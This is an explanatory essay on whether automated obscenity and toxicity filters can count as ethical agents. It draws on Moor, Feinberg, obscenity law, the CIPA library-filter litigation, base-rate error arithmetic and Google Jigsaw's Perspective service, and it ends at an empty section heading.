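# Can an automated filter for obscene or harmful content be an ethical agent?

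## Harm, obscenity and four kinds of ethical agent

An automated content filter is a program that blocks, removes, ranks down or flags material its operator does not want people to see. Libraries run filters on public computers, social networks run them on posts and pictures, and chatbot companies run them on users' requests. The targeted material is called obscene, indecent, toxic or harmful, among other terms. Judges, customs officers, editors and librarians used to make such decisions one item at a time, and some still do, but software now makes many of them before anyone has looked at the material.

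Whether a filter can be an ethical agent is a separate question from whether people may rightly hand it the decision. An ethical agent makes moral judgements, whereas a falling branch only affects people. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), the philosopher James Moor separates the two questions with the example of a robot that might be perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal. She would probably still want to decide for herself, with good reason. His earlier paper, *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it: many people may be able to take presidential decisions, but only one person at a time holds the office. Similarly, a filter might judge well and still not be entitled to decide. Conversely, a cash machine decides whether a customer gets money,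 and nobody thinks the bank must first show that the machine has a conscience, so a filter could fall well short of ethical agency and still be the right tool for a job.

### Harm, offence and obscenity

A filter for obscenity may be screening for offense rather than harm. Harming people means injuring their interests, such as their health, safety or livelihood. Offense is a state they dislike, such as disgust or embarrassment, which can pass without damaging those interests.

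The American philosopher Joel Feinberg spent much of his career on this distinction. In *Offense to Others* (1984), he examined the "offence principle", according to which preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a morally relevant reason for a legal prohibition, though not necessarily a sufficient one. For instance, in *Obscene words and the law*, he found it implausible that exposure to dirty words harms anyone. He thought the law could at most protect listeners from offence, and he would have made obscene language a crime only where the speaker uses it to harass.

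In his lecture *The Idea of the Obscene*, Feinberg (1980) described obscenity, in the everyday sense, as extreme vulgarity. He borrowed from Peter Glassen the idea that judgements of vulgarity and refinement are distinct from moral judgements. Picking one's nose is vulgar but hardly wicked, and a person of the highest character may have dreadful manners. Feinberg suspected that the idea of obscenity begins with the "yuk" of a parent whose crawling infant is about to eat a worm or used chewing gum. He also took an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, of a married couple whose sex in public is indecent, though the same act at home would be innocent. Conduct can be vulgar, indecent or obscene without having a victim in the sense that theft or assault does.

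Feinberg also held that someone who calls a picture obscene normally predicts that it would offend almost anyone, implies that it offends the speaker too, and endorses offence as the right response. But a person may use the word only to predict how others will respond, or only as a conventional label, as with "dirty joke". Feinberg had people in mind, but the analysis fits software rather well. A program that has learned from people's verdicts can predict reactions and apply labels, but it takes no offence itself. Whether it can be called an ethical agent depends in large part on whether it could ever endorse offence as the right response and explain why.

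Feinberg listed several grounds on which legislators and judges had defended bans on obscenity: that lustful thoughts are evil in themselves, that they corrupt the person who has them, that they lead some people to commit rape, and that disgusting displays are a nuisance to unwilling viewers. Only some of these grounds concern harm, and they conflict with one another. Judge Jerome Frank pointed out in 1956 that if obscenity is punishable because it makes sex attractive, then whatever makes sex disgusting should count as a public benefit. Anyone who builds an obscenity filter has to pick a ground, knowingly or not.

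Canadian law judges obscenity by the risk of harm. Under the definition in Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), which remained in force in June 2026, a publication is obscene if one of its dominant characteristics is the "undue exploitation of sex", alone or together with crime, horror, cruelty or violence. The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted "undue" in *R v Butler* (1992), after prosecutors brought 250 counts against the owner of a Winnipeg shop that sold and rented hard-core videotapes. In the extracts reprinted in York University's *Obscenity and Pornography*, Justice Sopinka held that sex combined with violence would almost always be undue. Sex without violence that degrades or dehumanises people could be undue if the risk of harm was substantial, while other explicit sex was generally tolerated unless its makers had used children. Courts were to estimate what the community would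 tolerate other people seeing, based on the degree of harm that might follow. By harm Sopinka meant that the material "predisposes persons to act in an anti-social manner", and his leading example was men's mistreatment of women. He ruled that enforcing a sexual morality merely because the community held it was no longer a legitimate aim.

This is a loose harm test. Robertson (1992), in *Obscenity*, a summary written for the Canadian Parliament, stresses that the Court required only a reasonable basis for concluding that harm would result, not proof. A judge could infer the risk from the material itself. The Court tightened the test in *R v Labaye* (2005), when it dropped the community tolerance standard and called for positive knowledge of harm or of a risk of harm. But *Reconstitutions of Harm*, a study of the later cases, concludes that judges still fill gaps in the evidence according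 to their own tastes.

The American test for obscenity, by contrast, has no element of harm. The test, set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), is based on community standards, patent offensiveness and a lack of serious value. The Court did consider harm in a companion case about two Atlanta cinemas, *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), where it accepted that a state may ban obscene films because of a possible link with antisocial behaviour, even though conclusive proof was lacking. The possibility of harm therefore helps to justify having the law, but a jury deciding whether a particular film is obscene need not consider whether the film hurt anyone.

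A program that perfectly reproduced American obscenity verdicts would therefore still not be judging harm. One that reproduced verdicts under *Butler* would be, in a sense, but it would have to distinguish degrading sex from merely explicit sex, and the amount of bare skin in a picture doesn't show the difference.

### Moor's four kinds

"Ethical agent" is as hard to define as "obscene". Moor proposed in 2006, and again in his 2007 essay, that the term covers at least four kinds of agent.

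An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Another is the robot camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the demand for slave boys to ride the camels. Every filter in use is an ethical-impact agent, because it changes what people can read or publish.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine must give out the right amount of money, so its makers have it check the customer's balance and often limit daily withdrawals. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue. Vice can also be built in. A home computer that a virus has caused to send spam is an implicit *unethical* agent. The labels classify machines by how ethics enters their workings, and applying one to a machine is not praise.

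Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, determine what should be done, and work out a resolution that fits the facts when principles conflict. Moor's examples are the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three ranked laws before they act. They must not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm, they must obey human orders, and they must protect their own existence. Moor had a low opinion of these laws, since a robot that took the duty to prevent harm literally might leave its owner and roam the world looking for people to rescue. For Moor, though, such a robot would still be acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", because it would be reasoning from principles. A cash machine, by contrast, pays out the correct sum as an honest bank teller would, but the honesty is that of the people who designed it.

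Full ethical agents make ethical judgements across a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of a mind to be directed at things). Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor thought it highly speculative whether a machine could ever become a full ethical agent, and he advised researchers to leave that question open and aim for explicit agents.

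The argument over filters concerns the border between implicit and explicit agents, which Moor did not draw sharply. In 2007 he wrote that the difference may in some cases be "only a matter of degree", and that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his 2009 restatement of the scheme for a wider audience, leaves out both remarks. He may have cut them for brevity, but the two versions can lead to different verdicts on the same program. Observers can settle the matter by watching what a program does across many cases if acting as if it had principles is enough, but somebody has to examine its internal workings if it must really have them.

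*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, makes the more basic objection that Moor never defines a moral agent, and adds that it is debatable whether even an aircraft's autopilot is an agent of any sort. The survey contrasts his scheme with a stricter definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, for whom an agent must be capable of intentional mental states that can produce actions. A moral agent must also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. On Himma's definition, neither the watch nor a filter that lacks a mind is an agent.

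Moor's weakest kind of ethical agent requires so little that the word "agent" adds almost no meaning. But the scheme still lets us compare machines without first settling whether they have minds. For the harder cases, Tolmeijer and colleagues supply a practical check. An explicit agent has normative premises (statements about what is right or ought to happen) that can be found directly in its programming or reasoning.

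### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor's 1979 distinction between clear and fuzzy standards helps show what would count as evidence that a company's filter judges obscenity well. Under clear standards, every decision is plainly correct or incorrect. A bet on a horse race is like this because the horse either wins or doesn't, and a bettor who keeps picking winners doesn't need a theory. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions can't be marked this way. Examples are grading essays and, for many people, choosing a career. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can ask why one essay got a lower mark than another and judge whether the answer holds up. Moor regarded clear and fuzzy standards as two extremes with many cases in between. As standards become fuzzier, justifications matter more because a record of right answers can show less.

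Computers could meet that demand in a small way even then. MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, used more than 200 if-then rules and could explain how it had reached a conclusion, so a physician who doubted a recommendation could check the reasoning. Experts disagree about some therapies, so nobody could write a perfect set of answers to test it against. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

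Whether a film degrades the people in it is a fuzzy question, unlike whether a web page contains a certain word. In *Butler*, Sopinka conceded that opinions on degradation ranged widely and that it could not be proved in the traditional way. Moor came to regard ethical decisions in general as subject to somewhat fuzzy standards, so in 2007 he expected a robot's justifications to be the most convincing evidence of its competence. Many filters output only a number, with no justification.

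### How a filter reaches a decision

The simplest filters block anything that matches an operator's list of forbidden words or web addresses. Anyone with access to the list can inspect it, which is an advantage, but the program matches letters without regard to meaning, so a block on "sex" also catches Essex. These filters are also easy to evade. The Prindle Institute's *Fighting Obscenity with Automation* describes how neo-Nazis put three parentheses on each side of a name to single out Jewish public figures for harassment. Twitter's own search function had difficulty finding the parentheses.

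A learned classifier uses examples instead of a list. People called annotators label many posts or pictures as acceptable or violating, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to make its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new post a score, often between 0 and 1, that reflects how strongly the post resembles those marked as violating. This score doesn't measure how bad the post is, so a mild insult in very familiar words may score higher than a cruel remark in unusual ones. A classifier that receives only an image also lacks the context to determine why someone shared it. Human moderators, as the Prindle Institute notes, can consider whether someone shared a violent image to glorify the violence or to condemn it.

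The operator then chooses a threshold, say 0.8, and the filter acts on every post that scores above it. The filter may flag an acceptable post (a false positive) or let a violating one through (a false negative). For any given classifier, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

How these errors add up depends heavily on the base rate, the share of posts that break the rules. If 5,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 4,500 violating posts and 9,950 acceptable ones.

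| | Violating posts | Acceptable posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 14,450 posts that the filter flags, only about 31% violate the rules. The rest, more than two in three, are acceptable posts. The filter catches 90% of violating posts and wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable ones, but there are so many more acceptable posts that the wrong flags outnumber the right ones. If *p* is the share of posts that violate the rules, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flags that are right is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *p* rose from 0.5% to 10%, about 91% of the same filter's flags would be right.

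Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The filter in the table classifies almost 99% of posts correctly, which is less than the 99.5% a program would get right by never flagging anything.

Now suppose the operator raises the threshold, so that the filter catches only 70% of violations but wrongly flags just 0.1% of acceptable posts. It flags 4,495 posts, and about 78% of them violate the rules. Nearly 9,000 people are spared a wrongful flag, but 1,000 more violating posts stay up. That is probably an improvement if the posts contain swear words, but it may well not be if they are credible threats. Choosing the threshold requires weighing the harm of wrongful flags against the harm of leaving violations up. In an ordinary filter, a person at the company does this, and the classifier produces the same scores whichever threshold they choose.

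The table's figures also depend on the assumption that exactly 5,000 posts violate the rules. When a rule uses a word like "degrading", that count comes from annotators, and other annotators might have produced a different one. If a second team read the same rule more strictly and counted 3,000 of the 9,950 false positives as violations, the share of correct flags would rise from 31% to 52% without any change to the filter.

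## Library filters under the Children's Internet Protection Act

In 2000 the US Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which required libraries to use filters if they accepted certain federal money for internet access. Libraries received this money as grants or through the E-rate, which cut their telecommunications charges by 20% to 90%. Education Week (2003) reported that schools on the E-rate had to filter too. A library could refuse the money, but the discounts were largest in poor areas, where refusing would hurt most.

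The Act named three legal categories of pictures. Filters had to block obscene pictures and child pornography for all users, and pictures "harmful to minors" when the user was a minor (anyone under 17). The Act covered only "visual depictions", so it did not apply to written stories, however explicit. Staff could switch a filter off for "bona fide research or other lawful purpose", but a library with E-rate discounts could do so only for adults.

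A group of libraries, readers and web publishers sued, and three federal judges heard the case. The *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2002) describes in detail how filters worked at the time and how often they made mistakes.

### What the Miller test asks for

A picture is obscene in American law only if it meets all three parts of the test from *Miller v. California* (1973). The Act's "harmful to minors" category uses a version of the same test with minors as the reference group. Nunziato (2007) examines each part in *Technology and Pornography*, and each requires information that a program analyzing a single picture doesn't have.

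The first part is whether the average person, by current community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. These standards are local. Nunziato points out that Salt Lake City may treat as obscene what New York protects, and the Court openly accepted this variation in *Miller*. A program would therefore have to know where the reader is and what the standards there are. It would also need the whole work, since one photograph from a long book may misrepresent the book. Because a web page reaches every community at once, two Supreme Court Justices argued in 2002 for a national standard on the internet.

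Under the second part, the work must show sexual conduct that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way. The state's list of acts is the closest thing in the test to one of Moor's clear standards, and a program that recognised images well could check a picture against it. But whether the depiction is patently offensive again depends on the judgement of the average member of the local community.

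The third part is whether the work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Appeal courts can overrule a local jury on this question. Nunziato's example is the film *Carnal Knowledge*, which a Georgia jury found obscene before the Supreme Court ruled that it wasn't. A program that learned to imitate juries would also learn mistakes like this one. It would also have to determine a picture's purpose, since the same photograph of a naked body could appear in a medical textbook or on a pornographic site.

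For minors, a program would have to ask all this again with a young reader in mind, and "minors" includes both six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds.

### How the filters worked

When someone in a library requested a web page, the filter checked the page's address against a list the vendor had compiled in advance, and blocked the page if the address was in a category the library had switched on. The three vendors that dominated the library market had lists of 200,000 to 600,000 addresses. In *Blacklisting Bytes*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, Finkelstein and Tien stressed that there was "no deep artificial intelligence here". Looking up an address does not involve weighing principles, which Moor expected of an explicit ethical agent.

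Any judgement involved went into compiling the list of blocked sites. Vendors first collected likely addresses by typing keywords into search engines, following links from directories of sexual sites, reading lists of newly registered names and searching their customers' logs. The Act was about pictures, but search engines could process only text, so this method missed pages of explicit photographs with no words on them.

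The vendors then sorted what they had collected, some with keyword searches and others with statistical classifiers that learned weights for words from documents people had already sorted. Keyword searches sometimes blocked harmless pages. Weinberg, in *Rating the Net*, describes a University of Kansas medical centre whose filter blocked the page of its own Archie R. Dykes Medical Library. In *A Critique of Filtering*, a talk to a National Research Council workshop, Haselton (2002) said that Cyber Patrol, one of the leading filters, had blocked the page of a friend called Frank because its list of dirty fragments included "ank", apparently short for "spanking".

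All the vendors in the case also used human reviewers, who could make finer distinctions, but each had only between eight and a few dozen of them. The web was growing by about 1.5 million pages a day. Finkelstein and Tien estimated that a person could judge about one page a minute, or 500 in a working day, so keeping up with the new pages alone would have taken 3,000 reviewers. None of the vendors trained its reviewers in the legal definitions or told them to consider community standards. Some reviewers probably blocked doubtful pages to be safe.

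To save labour, vendors blocked whole sites. Every page of Playboy's site, including interviews with politicians, went into a sexual category. N2H2, another leading vendor, classed all of the news magazine *Salon* as "Sex, Profanity" because it had a regular column about sex. Some vendors blocked numerical internet addresses, which thousands of unrelated sites might share. They also blocked translation services and Google's stored copies of old pages, because readers could use either to reach a forbidden page. Vendors seldom rechecked a site after classifying it, although the average web page lasted about 90 days.

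### Vendor categories and legal ones

Libraries could not select a category for material "obscene under *Miller*", because no vendor offered one. The judges found that no vendor's category matched any of the three in the Act. N2H2's categories included "Nudity", "Pornography", "Sex" and "Tasteless/Gross". The "Adult" category of its competitor Websense included "light adult humor and literature", which is text and so outside the Act, and its "Tasteless" category included "worthless or useless sites". The categories were the same in every town, and no court helped draw them up.

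N2H2 had something like the third part of *Miller*. A library could switch on exceptions such as "Education", "Medical" and "History", and the filter would then let through a page that was in both "Sex" and "Medical". In November 2001, 3.6% of the sites in "Sex" were also in "Education", 2.9% in "Medical" and 1.6% in "History". The exceptions were sensible, but they used a work's subject as the measure of its value, so they didn't help a serious novel or photograph that belonged to none of the listed subjects.

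Weinberg explains why better categories were hard to write. A vendor could use a rule, such as whether a picture shows exposed genitals, which different reviewers will apply in much the same way. But rules leave out things that matter. America Online banned certain words from its members' profiles, which stopped women from describing themselves as "breast" cancer survivors. The vendor could instead use a standard, such as whether nudity is "artistic" or "pornographic", which is closer to what parents want to know. But standards work only when the reviewers share values, which becomes less likely as the vendor hires more reviewers to cover more of the web.

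Vendors kept their lists secret, so libraries could not check the results for themselves. A librarian could test one address at a time, and add or remove addresses locally, but could not see everything in a category.

### The evidence in 2002

At the trial, each side tried to measure overblocking (false positives) and underblocking (false negatives). Chris Hunter, a graduate student who testified for the libraries, tested 200 sites and pages: 50 that a search engine generated at random, 50 from searches for popular terms, and 100 that he chose from political, religious, pornographic and other sites. Chris Lemmons, a government witness from a testing laboratory, collected 197 sites that he thought a filter should block by searching for explicit phrases and following links. He then searched for terms such as "breast feeding" and "safe sex" to find sites a filter might block by mistake. The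 judges set both estimates aside because neither collection was a random sample or necessarily resembled what library users read.

They paid more attention to two studies of library logs. Cory Finnell, a consultant whom the government had hired, and three colleagues checked whether the sites that filters had blocked in three public libraries fitted the vendor's own categories. David Biek, head librarian at the main branch in Tacoma, Washington, reviewed a random sample of blocks from his library.

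| Study and library | Filter | Blocks judged | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnell, Tacoma, August 2001 | Cyber Patrol | 836 | 6.3% |
| Finnell, Westerville, three days in October 2001 | Websense | 185 | 14.6% |
| Finnell, Greenville, two weeks in August 2001 | N2H2 | 1,607 | 5.4% |
| Biek, Tacoma, October 2000 | Cyber Patrol | 786 | 2% by the vendor's definition, 4% by the library's |

These figures are shares of what the filters blocked, not of acceptable pages. The judges accepted Finnell's figures only as minimums. He had kept no copies of the pages, so nobody could check his decisions, and under cross-examination he admitted that some sites he had counted as rightly blocked were harmless. He also counted each site once, no matter how many people had tried to reach it. Most importantly, he judged the filters by their vendors' definitions, which were much broader than the Act's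 definitions for adults. A filter could apply its vendor's definition of "nudity" correctly every time and still block a lot that was legal for adults. Biek's two figures show the effect of the definition, since his error rate doubled when he changed it.

Finnell's estimates of underblocking were very low. He sampled pages that the filters had let through and found that the filters should have blocked 1 of 159 in Westerville (0.6%) and 3 of 254 in Greenville (1.2%). The judges rejected these figures because he had divided by the number of pages let through instead of the number that should have been blocked. His method gives almost any filter a low rate if pornography is rare in the log. Suppose a log contains 1,010 sites, of which 10 are pornographic, and the filter misses 2 of the 10 but makes no other mistakes. The filter has missed 20% of the pornography, but Finnell's method divides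 the 2 misses by the 1,002 sites let through, which gives 0.2%.

The libraries' main evidence came from Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student and programmer. He gathered more than 500,000 addresses, mostly from parts of the Yahoo directory that had nothing to do with sex, such as "Government", and ran them through four filters. Of these, 6,777 were blocked under a sexual category by at least one filter. Joseph Janes, a professor of library science, then had 16 reviewers examine a random sample of the blocked sites. Of the 699 sites in the final sample, they judged 474 (67.8%) suitable sources for a public library and 165 of no value there, and they could not find the other 60. If the same share of all the blocked sites was suitable, the four filters together wrongly blocked a little under 1% of the addresses Edelman tried.

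Janes's method leaned towards finding errors, because two votes in a site's favour ended the review, while a vote against sent it to a second round. His test was whether a librarian would recommend the site, and a site can fail that test without being obscene. The judges discounted his figures somewhat, but concluded that Edelman's list contained at least a few thousand wrongly blocked pages. Cyber Patrol's maker seems to have agreed. After Edelman published the list, one of the company's employees visited his website, and when Edelman retested the addresses, the filter had unblocked almost 93% of those it had blocked before.

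Many of these errors are hard to explain. Cyber Patrol classed a Christian orphanage in Honduras as "Adult/Sexually Explicit". N2H2 blocked the home page of a Buddhist nun under "Nudity" and a fly-fishing outfitter in Alberta under "Pornography". Websense put a cancer treatment centre in Louisiana under "Sex" and a page about Willie O'Ree, the first Black player in the National Hockey League, under "Nudity". All four filters blocked a site about bad breath. A person who had read these pages could not have classified them this way, even using the vendors' own definitions, so it seems likely that nobody had read them.

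Haselton, who ran the anti-filtering site Peacefire.org and was open about his bias, had used a different sample, the first 1,000 ".com" names in alphabetical order. Cyber Patrol blocked 21 of them, and he judged 17 of those blocks to be plain mistakes, such as sites selling tools and home repair kits. His error rate was 81%, compared with Finnell's 6% for the same product. A Cyber Patrol representative suggested that a bug involving shared addresses was to blame and said the company had since fixed it in the versions that schools and libraries used.

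But the two figures could differ widely even without a bug, because the base rates of pornography differed. Many of the people the filter blocked in Tacoma were looking for sexual pages, so most of its blocks were correct. Few businesses at the start of an alphabetical list are pornographic, so a handful of mistaken blocks outnumbered the correct ones.

Haselton also tested the only home filter whose maker then claimed it could evaluate pictures as they arrived. His group put 50 pornographic and 50 other images at an address the software had no record of. It blocked none of them, so it did no better than chance. The company then added a feature that counted skin-coloured pixels. The group tested the new version on 50 pornographic images and 50 photographs of faces, and it scored exactly the same on both sets because it measured skin without identifying what the picture showed.

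The judges concluded that no "presently conceivable technology" could decide whether a picture was legally obscene or harmful to minors. One of their reasons, that image recognition was immature, no longer holds because the technology has improved enormously. But recognising every object in a photograph still does not determine which community's standards to apply or whether the work has serious value.

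### Why the Supreme Court upheld the Act

The district court struck down the library provisions. It applied strict scrutiny, which allows a restriction on speech only if it serves a compelling interest and no less restrictive method is available. The judges accepted that the interest was compelling, but they thought libraries had less restrictive methods, such as privacy screens, rules of conduct and optional filters.

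They also doubted that the power to switch off a filter solved the problem, because people were too embarrassed to ask. The library in Greenville, South Carolina, had received only 28 requests to unblock a site since August 2000, although its filter made many mistakes. Emmalyn Rood, who had used a library at 13 to read about her sexual identity, testified that she would not have asked a librarian to turn a filter off. People who did ask could wait between a day and a week.

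In June 2003 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. American Library Association (2003)*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four Justices, compared filtering to choosing books. He argued that libraries had always decided what to stock and had generally excluded pornography, so they could exclude it online too, and that a library that objected could decline the money. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a librarian who rejects a book has usually considered it or read a review, whereas a library with a filter leaves the decision to a vendor whose list it cannot read.

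Rehnquist's opinion had only four votes, short of a majority. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer supplied the other two votes for the result but, according to FindLaw's commentary on the case, did not join his reasoning. Both relied mainly on the fact that the filter could be turned off. Kennedy thought the challenge failed if a librarian would unblock material or disable the filter "without significant delay" for any adult who asked. Breyer thought asking was no more of a burden than requesting a book from closed stacks. Both left room for new lawsuits against libraries that failed to act promptly.

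For adults, at least, the Act survived because a person could overrule the filter. The Court did not hold that filters judge obscenity well. The two deciding Justices assumed that people would ask for the filter to be overruled, but the trial evidence suggests that many would not. *Web Porn Filters at Libraries Upheld*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that the Court had upheld the law without looking too closely at how it would work in practice. Justice David Souter, dissenting, compared the filters to "cutting pages out of an encyclopedia".

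### Protection, or a norm about sexuality

In *United States v. ALA*, its appeal to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice argued that Congress had paid for internet access so that people could learn, and did not want the same money to bring illegal and harmful pornography into libraries. It argued that a library that refuses to stock pornographic magazines may refuse the same pictures on a screen. It also argued that the Act targeted explicit sexual content, not anyone's point of view.

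Libraries had a real problem with sexual images on their terminals. In Tacoma, users aged 11 to 15 accounted for 41% of the blocks in 2000, and the judges believed these children were looking for sexual images. Some library users left explicit pictures on the screen for the next person to find. In Greenville, turnover was high among the reference librarians who worked in view of the terminals. But none of the libraries the government presented had systematic figures on misconduct before and after it installed filters, so nobody could tell how much the filters had helped.

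The philosopher Gordon Hull argued in 2009 that protecting children from pornography was only the Act's official purpose. On his reading, the Act enforced a norm about sexuality, and it also targeted information about homosexuality and contraception. Children's access to pornography made a persuasive example, but the effect was to create a "public" space from which sexual difference was already absent. Nobody had to punish a teenager for reading about being gay if the filter blocked the page. Hull also noted that the Tacoma figure shows that filters often blocked young users, but not that those users wanted pornography. Some of them may have been looking for pages that the filter blocked by mistake.

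The conduct of some vendors supports Hull. N2H2 classified the gay and lesbian chamber of commerce of southern Nevada as pornography. Weinberg records that an early version of SurfWatch blocked the International Association of Gay Square Dance Clubs. SurfWatch's maker unblocked most such sites after protests, but a representative of CYBERSitter defended the policy by saying that sexual orientation "has sex in the name". The policy was a decision about what young people should read, and better software would only have enforced it more thoroughly.

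Hull's objection is less convincing as an account of the Act itself. The Act covers only pictures, and it forbids federal agencies to set criteria for what suits minors, leaving that decision to local authorities. The filters also blocked churches, an anti-abortion group and the fly-fishing outfitter, and no norm of sexuality explains those mistakes. The objection is more convincing about the filters' effects. Mistakes about sexuality affected people like Rood, who had the most to lose by asking for help, whereas mistakes about fishing wasted some of an angler's time.

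In Haselton's view, vendors considered a site owner's clout as well as their written definition of hate speech when deciding what to block. He put anti-gay statements on free web pages and reported the pages to several vendors as hate speech, and they agreed to block them. He then revealed that he had copied every word from the sites of Focus on the Family, a large conservative Christian organisation, and the radio host Dr. Laura. He asked the vendors to block those sites too, but none had done so about six months later.

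### When the filter learns from its users

ACM's *Case Study* describes what might happen if a vendor let its users judge which pages to block. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, invented the vendor, Blocker Plus, to show how its code of ethics applies. Blocker Plus sells a filter to schools, libraries and parents. It begins with a central list like the ones above but can't keep the list up to date, so it trains a classifier on reports from its users and continues to train it after release. Activist groups use the reports to get the filter to block pages about same-sex marriage, vaccination and climate change, none of which the Act covers. The company closes the groups' accounts but keeps using the corrupted classifier, because the old one misses pages the company knows to be bad.

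When a filter learns from reports, its maker has to correct mistakes differently. Cyber Patrol's maker could work through Edelman's list and delete the matching entries from its blocklist, fixing each page without affecting the others. In Blocker Plus, the false reports have altered weights that affect decisions about every page, including pages not yet written. Its maker would have to identify the false reports and retrain the classifier.

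User reports also change the source of the standard. They may not reflect the community standards that *Miller* requires and the old vendors ignored. Unlike jurors, who are local and have one vote each, the people who report pages are those who care enough to do it, and they may live anywhere. An organised group can also report a page a thousand times.

The ACM regarded the original product as broadly consistent with its code of ethics, because children are a vulnerable group and adults can have the filter disabled. But it objected that the company had released a learning system without protecting it against misuse and had then failed to tell the public about the system's limits. It also blamed the activists, who were not entitled to abuse the reporting system just because anyone could use it.

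### The one-third rule

Congress had also tried to make websites check their visitors' ages. While libraries were installing filters, challengers to these age-check laws argued that filters would protect children with less harm to adults' speech. Nunziato observed in 2007 that the better filters became, the harder it would be to defend any other restriction in court.

That changed on 27 June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a 2023 Texas statute by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld* explains that the statute requires a commercial website to verify its visitors' ages if more than one-third of its content is "sexual material harmful to minors". The statute defines that material by an adjusted version of the obscenity test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement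 for Certain Websites*. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion, in the Federalist Society's summary, treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied only intermediate scrutiny. Under this more lenient test, a state need not show that it has chosen the least restrictive method, so the existence of good filters no longer defeats such a law.

The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* argues that the decision in that case must be limited to material harmful to minors and is unlikely to support wider controls on speech. The decision concerned the duties of website owners and did not change the library ruling, but it approved a different way of dividing the work between people and machines. A library filter is supposed to block particular pictures, whereas the Texas law requires an age check before a visitor can see any part of a site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation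 objects that adults must identify themselves even to see the other two-thirds of the site, which is not adult content. This resembles the old practice of blocking all of *Salon* because of one column, except that adults can get in by proving their age.

The fraction is a proxy for the kind of site being judged, and it can misclassify sites in either direction. A site with 400 sexual pages out of 1,000 is above the threshold. If its owner adds 300 pages of recipes, the share falls to 31% and the duty no longer applies, although every sexual page is still there. A platform with a million such pages among 100 million is far below the threshold. The result also depends on what is counted. A site with 60 explicit films and 140 short articles is 30% sexual by number of items but almost entirely sexual by hours of viewing.

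Weinberg's distinction suggests a defence. A voting age of 18 also excludes some mature people and admits some immature ones, but few of us would rather have an official assess each voter's maturity. A crude number is predictable and leaves less room for bias. But a person's age is on a birth certificate, whereas to work out whether a third of a website is harmful to minors, somebody has to judge whether each item is patently offensive for them and whether it has serious value for them.

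## Perspective and the scoring of toxic comments

Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, gave text numerical scores, whereas library filters sorted websites into categories such as "Nudity" and "Sex". A newspaper or forum sent Perspective a reader's comment and got back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity" and for related attributes such as insults and threats. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used it, in 18 languages and almost two billion times a day, and *The New York Times* was able to triple the number of articles open to comments. The service was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day.

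Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the world of video games. The developers concluded that abuse stops people from speaking. They cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed. Human moderators could protect a discussion, but there were far too many comments for them to read.

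### Two definitions of "toxic"

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. By this definition, a comment must be both ill-mannered and likely to drive somebody away. The people who labelled the training examples worked from a broader definition, under which either condition was enough. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the model therefore learned from labels that did not match the definition its users read.

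A cheerful obscenity about a referee is rude but probably won't drive anyone away. The comment "I see you work at the bakery on Mill Road" is polite but might frighten a stranger into closing their account. Neither is toxic under the public definition, but an annotator following the instructions could mark both. Rudeness is close to what Feinberg called vulgarity, whereas frightening people out of a discussion damages their interest in being able to take part. A single score therefore combined offence with something much closer to harm.

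The evidence that toxic comments drive people away is also mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that the posts had been holding their attention. The Pew survey is compatible with this result, since the same quarrel can keep onlookers reading and stop its target from posting. But the effect then depends on who is reading, which Perspective couldn't take into account because it received only the text.

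### From ten answers to one score

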